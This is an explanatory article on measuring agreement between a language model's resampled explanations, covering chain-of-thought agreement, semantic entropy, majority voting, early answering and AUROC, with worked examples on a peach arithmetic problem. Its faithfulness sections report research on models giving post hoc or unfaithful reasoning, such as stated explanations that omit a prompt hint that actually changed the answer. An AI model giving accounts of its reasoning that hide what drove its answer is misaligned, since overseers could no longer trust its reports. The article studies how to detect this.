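# Measuring how consistent a language model's sampled explanations are with entailment, and what the agreement scores show

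## What is compared, and what entailment means

When a user asks a large language model for reasons, it usually writes some along with its answer. When asked the same question again, it often gives partly different reasons. Researchers have devised scores for how much these sets of reasons agree. Many of these scores use a classifier that tests whether one sentence follows from another. A high score might be evidence that the answer is right, or that the written reasons are the ones that produced it, but it might also show only that the model repeats itself.

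*Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2023) includes an arithmetic problem in which Jake has 17 peaches, 11 fewer than Steven, and the question is how many Steven has. Suppose a model writes that Jake has 11 fewer peaches than Steven, that Jake has 17, and that Steven therefore has 17 + 11 = 28. On a second run, it writes that Steven has 11 more peaches than Jake and that adding 11 to 17 gives 28. On a third, it writes that Jake has 11 fewer peaches than Steven and that subtracting 11 from 17 gives 6. The reasoning text in each run is an *explanation*. The second and third runs, including both explanation and answer, are *resamples* of the first.

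### Resampling and paraphrasing

The runs differ because the software draws each token at random. At every step the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and a setting called temperature, T, adjusts those probabilities before the draw. A token with probability p gets the new weight p^(1/T), and the software then rescales the weights to sum to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06, while a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.67 and 0.33. When the temperature is near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token, so the resamples are nearly identical.

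An agreement score depends partly on the sampling temperature, which has nothing to do with the question. If the temperature is low enough, any model's samples will agree on any question, and if it is too high, the answers get worse. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) sampled short answers to trivia questions and found that an intermediate temperature of 0.5 was best for telling right answers from wrong ones.

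Resampling keeps the wording of the question fixed. One can also reword the question (how many peaches does Steven possess?) and compare the explanations, which Tanneru and colleagues treat as a separate test. A model's answers can be consistent under resampling and still change when the question is reworded. According to *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), models may give very different spreads of answers to rewordings that mean the same thing, so the spread for one wording may not reflect the model's uncertainty about the underlying meaning. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) uses five machine-written paraphrases of each question to estimate ambiguity in the input. In *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Lai, Zhang and Nissim (2025) varied the input and mostly took the likeliest token at each step instead of sampling. When they changed only the order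 of the worked examples in the prompt, on average more than 90 percent of a model's answers to a math problem matched its most common answer. Agreement was lower when they changed the phrasing and lowest across languages.

### Entailment and its three labels

To decide whether two differently worded sentences agree, researchers use a relation from computational linguistics called textual entailment. *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007), a report on a public competition, defines a text as entailing a hypothesis if a person with ordinary language skills and background knowledge can infer from the text that the hypothesis is most likely true. The competition's guidelines counted very probable inferences as entailments and assumed common knowledge, such as that a country's capital lies in that country. However, the text had to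 support the whole hypothesis. Entailment is also one-directional, so the hypothesis need not entail the text.

This is looser than logical entailment, in which the first statement cannot be true while the second is false. In an example from *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018), "There are Algerians in Paris" textually entails "There are Algerians in France", even though Paris could logically have belonged to another country. The paper also points out that textual entailment is stricter in one respect. A set of mathematical axioms does not textually entail a difficult theorem, because almost nobody reading the axioms could infer it. The paper proposes a slightly different definition, which requires that a typical reader be justified in inferring the hypothesis outright. Under that definition, "John entered the raffle" does not entail "John lost", even if the raffle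 has a million tickets and he has very probably lost.

The theorem example implies that textual entailment is not transitive, since each line of a long proof may textually entail the next while the first line does not textually entail the last. A short explanation that skips to its result may therefore fail to match a longer one that spells out every step, even when the two are logically equivalent.

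The 2007 competition mainly asked for a yes or a no, with a pilot task that split the noes into "contradicted" and "unknown". Three labels later became standard. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected 570,152 labeled sentence pairs by showing workers the caption of a photo and asking for new captions. Their instructions used "Two dogs are running through a field" as the model caption, with one example for each label:

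- *Entailment*, a caption that is definitely true of the photo: "There are animals outdoors."
- *Neutral*, a caption that might be true: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- *Contradiction*, a caption that is definitely false: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

Labeling two sentences a contradiction assumes that they describe the same thing. "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "a boat sank in the Atlantic" conflict only if they refer to the same boat. Explanations of a single question usually meet that condition, since they concern the same Jake and the same peaches. The neutral label needs care because it covers compatible extra detail as well as irrelevance. Two explanations that give different sound reasons will be labeled neutral, so a failure to match doesn't mean that they conflict. People also find the neutral label hard to apply. Bowman and colleagues had about a tenth of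 their sentence pairs labeled five times. All five labels agreed for 58 percent of those pairs, and agreement was lowest on neutral.

An entailment classifier is a neural network trained on pairs like these, and it is typically far smaller than the language model under study. For example, *nli-deberta-v3-large*, available on Hugging Face, takes an ordered pair of sentences and returns three scores, one per label. These scores are usually then converted into probabilities that sum to one. The sample code for *DeBERTa-v3-base-mnli*, another model on Hugging Face, trained on 392,702 pairs, prints them as percentages. Given "A man is eating pizza" followed by "A man eats something", a good classifier puts most of the probability on entailment. If the order is reversed, it should favor neutral, because the man may be eating soup. Each number is the probability that a label applies, not the share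 of the hypothesis that the text supports, and classifiers sometimes get labels wrong.

### Four comparisons

Such a classifier accepts any two texts, so a reader can easily lose track of which two a given method compares. The peach question illustrates the possible pairs.

| Texts compared | Example | What a match indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation with explanation | "Jake has 11 fewer peaches than Steven" and "Steven has 11 more peaches than Jake" | The same reason turns up in both samples |
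| Question with explanation | The question and "Jake has 17 peaches" | The reason rests on facts in the question |
| Explanation with its own answer | "Taking 11 from 17 leaves 6" and the answer 6 | The answer follows from the reasons beside it |
| Answer with answer | 28 and 28 | The samples reach the same result |

These comparisons can give different results. The run that ended in 6 and the run that ended in 28 share an opening sentence, so their explanations partly agree even though their answers differ. The answer 6 also follows from the faulty subtraction in its own explanation. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026), which is about checking explanations against their own answers, acknowledges that a model can pass with reasoning it made up after reaching its answer. A failure is more informative because it shows that something has gone wrong, whatever the cause.

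Lai and colleagues define "reasoning consistency" as the share of solutions that reach the most frequent final answer. The term is confusing because this measures agreement between answers, and two solutions can reach the same answer with no reasons in common.

### Voting and semantic entropy

The first approach was to compare final answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 explanations per question at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7, extracted the final answer from each and took a majority vote. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 56.5 percent with a single explanation to 74.4 percent. The method is still a common baseline, and *PoTRE* (2026) runs it with 8 and 16 samples.

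In this procedure the explanation is a means of reaching an answer, and only the answers are counted in the vote. Wang and colleagues chose this because they hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones do. If so, several different routes to 28 are better evidence for 28 than one route repeated. That is hard to reconcile with any score that marks an answer down because its explanations differ.

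Voting needs answers that a program can recognize as identical, and free text rarely obliges. Wang and colleagues suggested that the method might extend to open-ended answers given a good test of whether two of them agree. Kuhn and colleagues supplied one with *semantic entropy*, which has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other. The classifier sees the question together with each answer, because "Paris." on its own asserts nothing.
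3. Add up the probability p(c) of each cluster c and compute the entropy, −Σ p(c) ln p(c), which is zero when every answer has the same meaning and grows as the probability spreads out.

Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if the three strings are treated as different answers. Merging the two Paris answers gives clusters of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a variant for when the model's probabilities are unavailable, which uses the fraction of samples in each cluster instead. Seven samples for Paris and three for Rome would give 0.61. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces the entailment classifier and groups answers by the distance between numerical representations of their meaning.

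The two-way test can be too strict. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a question about when a television service launched. Some samples gave the exact date, 1 October 1998, and others only the year. The date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the two kinds of sample in separate clusters and wrongly flagged the model's answer as unreliable.

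Semantic entropy compares the meanings of answers and, like voting, ignores the reasons given for them. It also cannot simply be applied to whole explanations. Farquhar and colleagues note that longer passages contain many claims and may agree only in part, and that a resampled biography may discuss family where the original discussed a profession. They therefore broke each passage into separate claims and wrote questions for each one. Explanations pose the same problem, so scores that compare them need a *matching rule* for choosing which sentences to pair. Chain-of-thought agreement, which Tanneru and colleagues proposed, is an early example of such a score.

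### Stability, correctness and faithfulness

Agreement between explanations directly measures stability, the tendency of a model to give the same reasons when asked again. Samples alone are enough to measure stability, but checking whether the answer is correct requires an answer key or some other outside standard.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what led the model to its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it gives a causally correct, simplified account of the model's computation. The stated steps must have helped produce the conclusion, and the conclusion must depend on them, but the explanation need not mention every internal operation. Reading an explanation cannot establish that it is faithful, so researchers usually have to change something, such as a hint in the prompt or a step in the reasoning, and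 see whether the answer changes.

Any of these properties can occur without the others. A model that absorbed a common misconception in training may give the same wrong answer for the same wrong reasons every time, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not help with systematic errors. A model might also solve the peach sum by addition on one run and by algebra on the next, and be right both times with little overlap in wording. Explanations can also agree without being faithful. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) recounts experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which suggesting a wrong answer in the prompt changed models' answers without a corresponding change in their stated reasoning. Since every resample starts from the same prompt, all the explanations could agree and still leave out the suggestion.

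### Ranking answers and giving probabilities

Most tests of these scores concern correctness, and the usual yardstick is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the version that counts a tie as half:

AUROC = P(C⁺ > C⁻) + ½ P(C⁺ = C⁻)

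Here C⁺ is the score of a correct answer and C⁻ the score of a wrong one. Suppose three correct answers have agreement scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers have 0.7 and 0.3. Of the six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the correct one scores higher in four, the two tie at 0.7 in one, and the wrong one scores higher in one, 0.7 to 0.4. Counting the tie as half, the AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

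AUROC does not measure calibration. If scores are calibrated, answers that score 0.4 are right 40 percent of the time. Halving all five scores in the example leaves the AUROC at 0.75, because the order does not change, but anyone reading the scores as probabilities would then think each answer half as likely to be right. If all five answers instead scored 0.6, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, because three of the five are correct. But every pair would tie, so the AUROC would be 0.5 and the scores would be useless for picking out the wrong answers.

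An agreement score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80 percent chance of being right. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC, a ranking measure, for answer agreement, partly for this reason and partly because a small number of samples allows only a few distinct scores. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that a pure ranking is less useful in deployment, where people need to know what the numbers mean.

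Anyone who uses a score to decide which answers to trust also has to pick an *acceptance threshold*. In the example, accepting scores of 0.7 and above keeps two of the three correct answers and one of the two wrong ones. Even with a well-calibrated score, a threshold can discard many correct answers. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that cutting the error rate from 25 to 5 percent means discarding 52 percent of the correct answers. That loss drops below 5 percent only once the AUROC reaches about 0.95. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across the 30 combinations of model and task that Farquhar and colleagues tried.

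## An early sentence-level score: chain-of-thought agreement

Chain-of-thought agreement (CoTA) compares two explanations step by step and returns the share of steps that have a counterpart in the other explanation. Tanneru and colleagues presented it at a workshop in 2023 and published the full paper at the AISTATS conference in 2024. They claim that explanations agree more when the answer is correct, though their evidence is patchy. They also claim that faithful explanations agree more, but they offer little evidence for this.

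### The formula

Suppose explanation A has N_a steps and explanation B has N_b. An entailment classifier checks every step a_i of A against every step b_j of B. E(a_i, b_j) is 1 if the two steps entail each other and 0 if they don't. The agreement between the explanations is

CoTA(A, B) = [Σ_i max_j E(a_i, b_j) + Σ_j max_i E(a_i, b_j)] / (N_a + N_b)

Since E is always 0 or 1, the "max" for a step is 1 if the step has any match in the other set of steps and 0 otherwise. The first sum therefore counts the steps of A that have a match in B, and the second counts the steps of B that have a match in A. Dividing by the total number of steps gives a value between 0 and 1.

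In the peach problem, the first run had three steps (the difference between Jake and Steven, Jake's 17 peaches, and the addition), and the second had only the difference and the addition. Suppose the classifier matches the difference and the addition across the two runs but finds no match for "Jake has 17 peaches". Then two of the three steps in the first run and both steps in the second have a match, so the agreement is (2 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.8.

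To score an explanation, Tanneru and colleagues compare it with each of N others and take the average:

UNC = (1/N) Σ_k CoTA(A_k, A_original)

They call this average "uncertainty", which is confusing because a higher score means more agreement. A score of 1 means that every step has a match, and 0 means that none does. When they discuss their results, they mostly call it "explanation confidence", which fits better.

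The average covers every resample, including those that reached a different answer. The run that ended in 6 shares only its opening sentence with the first run, so their agreement is (1 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.4, and averaging over both resamples gives the first run a score of 0.6. A low score may therefore mean only that the runs reached different answers, which counting the final answers would show without a classifier. The paper compares its score with the confidence that models state in words, but not with answer agreement, so we can't tell from its results how much comparing sentences adds to comparing answers.

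The 0.4 also comes entirely from a sentence that restates the question, which the formula weights the same as the arithmetic step. The formula ignores the order of the steps. It also lets one step match several others, so an explanation that repeats a shared fact three times gets credit three times.

Tanneru and colleagues chose all-or-nothing matches so that the score would not depend on how a classifier spreads its probabilities. Two classifiers might both label a pair as entailment, one with probability 0.75 and the other with 0.98. If the score averaged these probabilities, the same explanations would look less stable under the first classifier. Rounding seems to have lost little information on the three arithmetic datasets, where the probabilities from two classifiers clustered near 0 and 1, and the paper reports nearly identical scores with five different classifiers. The drawback is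 that a pair that narrowly misses the entailment label gets no credit.

### The experiments

The paper obtains its comparison explanations in two ways. In "sample probing", OpenAI's InstructGPT writes ten paraphrases of the question, and the model under study explains its answer to each. In "model probing", the model produces five explanations for the same question at temperature 1. Only model probing is resampling in the sense used so far.

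The questions came from five datasets, with 100 drawn at random from each. GSM8K, SVAMP and ASDiv contain math word problems. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and Sports Understanding has questions about whether a sentence about sports is plausible. The models were InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and, for a comparison on GSM8K, GPT-4. Newer models have long surpassed all three. A DeBERTa classifier did the matching.

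Tanneru and colleagues also tested a simpler kind of explanation, in which the model lists the words in the question that mattered most to its answer. Agreement between two lists is the share of the top three words that appear at the same rank in both.

The paper compared both scores with *verbalized confidence*, a percentage that the model gives its own explanation when asked. This averaged 94.46 percent across the five datasets and both kinds of explanation. In the paper's worked example, every step of the peach solution gets 100 percent. Identical scores can't rank answers, but a high average doesn't rule out a useful ranking, since scores between 93 and 97 could still rank answers well. The paper reports no AUROC, which would measure how well they do.

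Later evidence on stated confidence is mixed. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared 24 ways of estimating confidence from a model's outputs alone. They warn that stated confidence may reflect a learned style of communication more than what the model knows. But methods that combined stated confidence across several samples generally did well on open-ended questions.

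### Do correct answers have more stable explanations?

According to the paper, explanations of correct answers have higher agreement than those of wrong answers across all five datasets and both kinds of probing. Its appendix reports a t-test for each combination of dataset and probing method. The t-statistic is the average agreement score of correct answers minus that of wrong ones, divided by the standard error of that difference, so a positive value means correct answers had higher agreement. The p-value, in brackets below, is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the two groups had the same true average.

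| Dataset | GPT-3.5, paraphrases | GPT-3.5, resamples | InstructGPT, paraphrases | InstructGPT, resamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −0.10 (0.92) | 0.74 (0.46) | 1.57 (0.12) | 3.24 (0.002) |
| SVAMP | 1.79 (0.08) | 1.23 (0.22) | 2.64 (0.01) | 0.77 (0.45) |
| ASDiv | 1.30 (0.20) | 1.79 (0.08) | 3.76 (0.0003) | 5.18 (<0.0001) |
| StrategyQA | −0.28 (0.78) | −0.98 (0.33) | −0.16 (0.87) | −0.10 (0.92) |
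| Sports Understanding | 1.39 (0.17) | 1.09 (0.28) | −0.85 (0.40) | 0.70 (0.49) |

Only 4 of the 20 p-values fall below the usual cutoff of 0.05. All four are for InstructGPT on arithmetic, and none are for GPT-3.5. Luck is unlikely to explain all four, since 20 tests of a nonexistent effect would produce about one such result on average. Three of them also fall below the stricter cutoff of 0.0025 (0.05 divided by 20), which corrects for the number of tests.

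The sign of the difference depends on the type of question. On the arithmetic datasets, 11 of the 12 t-statistics are positive, including five of the six for GPT-3.5. On the two commonsense datasets, only three of eight are positive, and all four for StrategyQA are negative. The table therefore supports the claim in the paper's text only for arithmetic problems, where correct answers tend to have more stable explanations for InstructGPT and perhaps for GPT-3.5.

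The lack of a detected effect for GPT-3.5 is weak evidence that no effect exists, because the 100 questions may include very few wrong answers. The table doesn't give the counts, but suppose the model gets 90 questions right and 10 wrong, and the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of the difference is then 0.2 × √(1/90 + 1/10), or about 0.067. For the test to have an 80 percent chance of reaching p < 0.05, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.19. Average scores of 0.79 for correct answers and 0.60 for wrong ones would differ by that much.

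If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, such a gap corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75. This test would miss a moderately useful score, one with a true AUROC of 0.70, about four times in ten. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the detectable gap shrinks to 0.57s, an AUROC of about 0.66. So the two p-values of 0.08 for GPT-3.5 are compatible with either a useful signal or no signal.

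The same arithmetic gives firmer results for the highest and lowest t-statistics. The t-statistic of 5.18 for InstructGPT on ASDiv implies an estimated AUROC of at least 0.77, no matter how many of the 100 answers were right. If a model got around 30 of the StrategyQA questions wrong, t-statistics at or below zero would be hard to reconcile with an AUROC much above 0.6.

The paper reports that the trend also holds for GPT-4 on GSM8K, and at temperatures of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. But the temperature check used InstructGPT on ASDiv, where the effect was already strongest, so it provides little evidence about whether the effect exists elsewhere.

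### Early answering

The claim about faithfulness relies on a test called *early answering*, which Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced. The procedure has three steps:

1. Cut the explanation off after each sentence, beginning with the empty explanation.
2. Give the model the question with each shortened explanation and ask for an answer.
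3. Count how often that answer matches the one the model gave after the full explanation.

If the answers match from the start, the later sentences didn't change the answer, and the reasoning may be *post hoc*, or written after the answer was settled. For example, a model that answers 28 after reading only "Jake has 11 fewer peaches than Steven" didn't need the rest of its explanation. If it answers 6 until it reaches the line with the addition, it needed the later sentences to change its answer.

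Lanham and colleagues ran the test on a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model, using eight multiple-choice tasks and 100 explanations per question. They plotted the share of matching answers against the amount of explanation kept and measured the area above the curve, which is zero if shortening the explanation never changes the answer. The area was 0.44 for AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and 0.02 for the easier of two sets of school science questions. The explanation changed the model's answer more than 60 percent of the time on AQuA and less than 10 percent of the time on the three tasks with the smallest areas.

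These differences partly reflect how hard the questions were. Without an explanation, the model got 28 percent of the AQuA questions and 96 percent of the easy science questions right. If a model can answer a question unaided, it will probably give the same answer after reading its own reasoning.

In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) ran a simplified version of the test, which only compares the answers given with and without an explanation, on three families of openly available models. Weak models often kept the same answer because they favored a particular letter, such as A. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the score by how often a model chose the same letter after they shuffled the options. On the corrected measure, more accurate models looked less faithful, and accuracy accounted for 74 percent of the variation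 in scores (R² = 0.74). They concluded that the measure may not be a valid test of faithfulness.

Lanham and colleagues caution that reasoning can be post hoc and still faithful, or not post hoc and still unfaithful. A model might add 17 and 11 internally, get 28, and then write out that same sum. Early answering would count the explanation as post hoc even though it is accurate. They also note that they had no independent way to see the model's internal reasoning.

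### A correlation across five datasets

Tanneru and colleagues used early answering to give each dataset a single faithfulness score, and noted that earlier work had not measured the faithfulness of individual explanations. Their version starts from the first sentence, so it leaves out the empty explanation. That omission matters because Lanham and colleagues had found that the empty explanation predicted the full results so well that they used it alone for their experiments on model size.

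The paper then plots the average agreement of InstructGPT's explanations on each dataset against that dataset's faithfulness score. Four of the five datasets follow an upward trend. The paper concludes from this that uncertainty estimates can be used to test whether an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning.

Five datasets are too few to support that conclusion. A correlation coefficient computed from five points has to exceed 0.88 to reach p < 0.05. If the trend means that at least four of the datasets rise in order, 17 of the 120 possible orderings qualify, so chance alone would produce such a pattern about 14 percent of the time.

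Two differences between the datasets could also combine to produce the upward trend, even if agreement had no bearing on the faithfulness of any particular explanation. First, StrategyQA and Sports Understanding each allow only two answers, so a blind guess from a shortened explanation matches the final answer about half the time, while a blind guess at a number almost never does. This makes explanations on the arithmetic datasets look more faithful, regardless of their content. Second, arithmetic explanations may agree with each other more because they reuse the numbers in the question, while two explanations of a commonsense answer can cite different facts.

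A correlation between dataset averages can't rule out the opposite relationship within a single dataset. On an easy question, a model is likely to write much the same explanation every time and to know the answer before it writes anything, so agreement would be high and the early answering score low. On a harder question, the model might depend on its written steps and choose different ones each time.

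### Early answering on individual explanations

Researchers have since applied early answering and similar tests to single explanations, with poor results. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compares several of these tests with human judgments of whether an explanation is faithful. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement. On the LogiQA logic questions, early answering scored between −15 and 13 across four models.

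*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) used the same human labels to test two measures closely related to early answering. The first measures how much the model's answer probabilities shift as it reads each further step, and the second measures how much the probability of its answer changes when a single step is missing. Larger shifts are supposed to indicate a more faithful explanation, but explanations labeled unfaithful tended to have larger shifts. The AUROCs were 0.374 and 0.349, both worse than guessing. The paper suggests that a model that has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, whereas a made-up justification is closely tied to its answer and stops supporting it when a step is missing.

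The human labels are also imperfect. Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators probably knew which answers were correct, and 69 percent of the explanations labeled unfaithful accompanied wrong answers. They therefore also used explanations that never mentioned a hint that had changed the model's answer. The test with a missing step again scored below 0.5, at 0.389 for a Llama model and 0.251 for a Qwen model. However, the genuine explanations in that comparison came from problems the models could already solve, where a missing step should make little difference.

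Some researchers still rely on early answering. *CASE* (2026), a paper on training models to give more faithful explanations, uses it as a main measure and cites a 2025 comparison by Zaman and Srivastava that ranked it among the most reliable. Angdembay and colleagues cite 2025 work by the same two researchers for the finding that prominent faithfulness measures often do no better than a random baseline. These findings can both be true if all the measures are weak. *LIFT* (2025) uses a graded version that measures how much the answer's log-probability falls when a step and everything after it are removed, so it can detect a step's effect even if the answer stays the same.

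Other methods use shortened explanations to predict correctness, and they treat early commitment to an answer as evidence that it is right. *STEP* (2026) cuts the explanation off at each step, records which answer the model favors, and uses the sequence of favored answers to estimate whether the final answer is correct. It draws on earlier work in which the intermediate steps of correct solutions consistently favored the final answer. Early answering treats this same behavior as a sign of post hoc reasoning, so a score that rewards it may identify correct answers better but measure faithfulness worse. However, *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) had models continue from partial explanations and found that correct answers were not always more stable than wrong ones, because a model can settle on a wrong answer very early.

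### How later work has used the score

CoTA remains a reference point for explanation-based scores. Wang and Zhang list it among the methods that directly give a confidence value between 0 and 1, which corrects the confusing name. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models for Question Answering* (2025) is a separate paper with a very similar title. It aims to provide statistical guarantees about explanations, including when the input is noisy, instead of a raw score.

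*Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations* (Da, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the closest follow-up, keeps the formula as a baseline but changes the matching rule. In the original definition, two steps match only if each entails the other. In the new version, the step under examination only has to entail its counterpart, and the match threshold is 0.7. Da and colleagues also object that the score treats an explanation as a flat list of steps. In their alternative, the model breaks its reasoning into sub-questions and answers and links them in a graph, and the score depends on how much one graph must change to become another.

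They tested the scores on five newer models, including GPT-4o-mini and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, again using early answering as the standard of faithfulness. They drew 1,000 random subsets of 20 questions from each dataset and correlated the scores across these subsets instead of across datasets. This removes the effect of differences between arithmetic and commonsense datasets, but it still doesn't test the scores on individual explanations.

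Across GSM8K and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, CoTA's correlations with faithfulness ranged from −0.40 to 0.08, and nine of the ten were between −0.22 and 0.08. The sign is hard to interpret because Da and colleagues treat every score as a measure of uncertainty, and so count a negative correlation as a success, but the formula they give for CoTA measures agreement. They don't mention reversing it. The −0.40 for DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K supports the original claim if they did and contradicts it otherwise. Most of the other correlations are close to zero either way. Their graph-based score did better on GSM8K with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, at −0.35 and −0.43, but its correlation for Microsoft's Phi-4 on that dataset was 0.12, in the wrong direction.

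## Three explanations of one sum, scored under different matching rules

Changing the matching rule can reverse the ranking of two resamples, even when the classifier's labels all stay the same. The peach problem is small enough to show this by hand.

Jake has 17 peaches, 11 fewer than Steven. Explanation A is the original, slightly shortened from Tanneru and colleagues. B and C are resamples made up for this comparison, and they differ from the runs described earlier.

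- **A:** (A1) Jake has 11 fewer peaches than Steven. (A2) Jake has 17. (A3) Steven has 17 + 11 = 28.
- **B:** (B1) Steven has 11 more peaches than Jake. (B2) Jake has 17. (B3) Steven has 17 − 11 = 6.
- **C:** (C1) Taking 11 from Steven's peaches leaves Jake's 17. (C2) Steven has 28.

B starts from the right facts and then subtracts where it should add. C reaches the right answer in two sentences.

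These labels were assigned by hand, and a real classifier might label some pairs differently. A1 and B1 entail each other, as do A2 and B2, while A3 and B3 contradict each other. C1 entails both A1 and A2, because it gives both the difference between the two boys and Jake's 17. Neither A1 nor A2 entails C1, since each gives only half of it. A3 and C2 entail each other if the reader takes 17 + 11 = 28 as common knowledge. Every other pair is neutral.

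One of those neutral labels is debatable. If Steven has 6 peaches and Jake has 11 fewer, Jake has minus 5, so a strict reader could say B3 contradicts A1. The neutral label is based on the assumption that most readers wouldn't do that subtraction.

| Matching rule | B (answer 6) | C (answer 28) | Closer to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual matches, averaged over the sentences of both explanations | 0.67 | 0.40 | B |
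| One-to-one mutual matches, divided by the longer list | 0.67 | 0.33 | B |
| Share of A's sentences that follow from a sentence of the resample | 0.67 | 1.00 | C |
| Share of A's sentences that a sentence of the resample contradicts (lower is closer) | 0.33 | 0 | C |
| Final claim only | 0 | 1 | C |

The top row is CoTA, which is (2 + 2)/(3 + 3) for B and (1 + 1)/(3 + 2) for C. The second row is the number of matched pairs, two for B and one for C, divided by three, the length of the longer explanation in both cases. In the third row, B supports A1 and A2 but not A3, while C supports all three.

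### Why the rules disagree

B scores 0.67 because two of its sentences restate the question, a weakness already seen in CoTA. The effect grows with the number of facts in the question. Two explanations that restate the same ten facts and differ only in the last step would score 10/11, or 0.91. Comparing only the final claims avoids this, but when the answer is a number, that just checks whether the answers match, which doesn't require a classifier.

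C scores poorly in the top two rows because C1 combines the steps in A1 and A2. C includes everything in A, but C1 isn't equivalent to any single sentence in A, so A1, A2 and C1 all go unmatched. A low score for this reason reflects how the model divided the steps into sentences, and isn't evidence that the answer is wrong.

The scores also depend on the direction of entailment. The scores in the third row are based on whether A's sentences follow from C's. If we instead test whether C's sentences follow from A's, C's score drops from 1.00 to 0.50, because no single sentence of A entails C1. B's score stays at 0.67, so B now ranks above C.

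The direction of entailment also changes the ranking inside the CoTA formula, even though the formula counts steps from both explanations. In the version that Da and colleagues use as a baseline, a step counts if it entails some step of the other explanation. One of A's steps and both of C's pass that test, so their agreement is 3/5, or 0.60, just below B's 0.67. If a step instead had to follow from some step of the other explanation, all three of A's steps and one of C's would pass, and the agreement would be 0.80, putting C ahead of B.

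Other rules fall between requiring one direction and requiring both. Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.98 that C1 entails A2 and 0.02 for the reverse. Requiring both directions gives no match, averaging them gives 0.50, and taking the higher one gives 0.98. Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, take the higher one. They asked models to restore scrambled four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean and explain them, then compared the explanations with reference definitions. They describe this as a test of compatibility, not strict equivalence. It suits definitions, which can be fuller or briefer without being wrong, but it is too loose for resamples, because "Steven has some peaches" would match "Steven has 28 peaches".

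### A sentence against a whole passage

One way to handle merged steps is to give the classifier more text at once. A1 and A2 together entail C1, so a classifier that reads all of A before judging C1 should find the match. Whether classifiers can handle that much text was an open question before anyone applied them to resamples.

*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) studied how to detect claims in news summaries that the article doesn't support. Earlier attempts used classifiers trained on single sentences to judge whole documents, and one reached only 52 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. In the paper's opening example, a classifier gives a probability of 0.91 that a four-sentence article entails a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the article supports the summary's last sentence.

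Their alternative has three steps:

1. Run the classifier on every pair of an article sentence and a summary sentence, and put the entailment probabilities in a grid.
2. For each summary sentence, keep the highest probability in its column.
3. Average these maximums.

In the same example the maximums are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The low value identifies the unsupported sentence, and the average falls to 0.67.

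Laban and colleagues tested different ways of dividing the texts on six datasets. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on consistent and inconsistent summaries. The advantage of comparing single sentences depended on the classifier. With a classifier trained on a standard entailment dataset, comparing whole texts gave 56.4 percent and comparing sentences gave 70.3 percent. When the classifier was also trained on VitaminC, a second dataset, both methods scored 72.1 percent.

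They also tried splitting the article into blocks of two sentences while still judging the summary one sentence at a time. This improved accuracy by 0.3 to 0.9 points over single sentences in all four versions they tried. In the peach example, a block containing A1 and A2 would entail C1. But the blocks don't overlap, so an extra opening sentence in A would put A1 and A2 in different blocks and the match would disappear. Checking a whole summary against one article sentence at a time did badly, with 58.7 percent accuracy for the first classifier. Checking C1 against A1 alone has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the hypothesis contains more than the premise can support.

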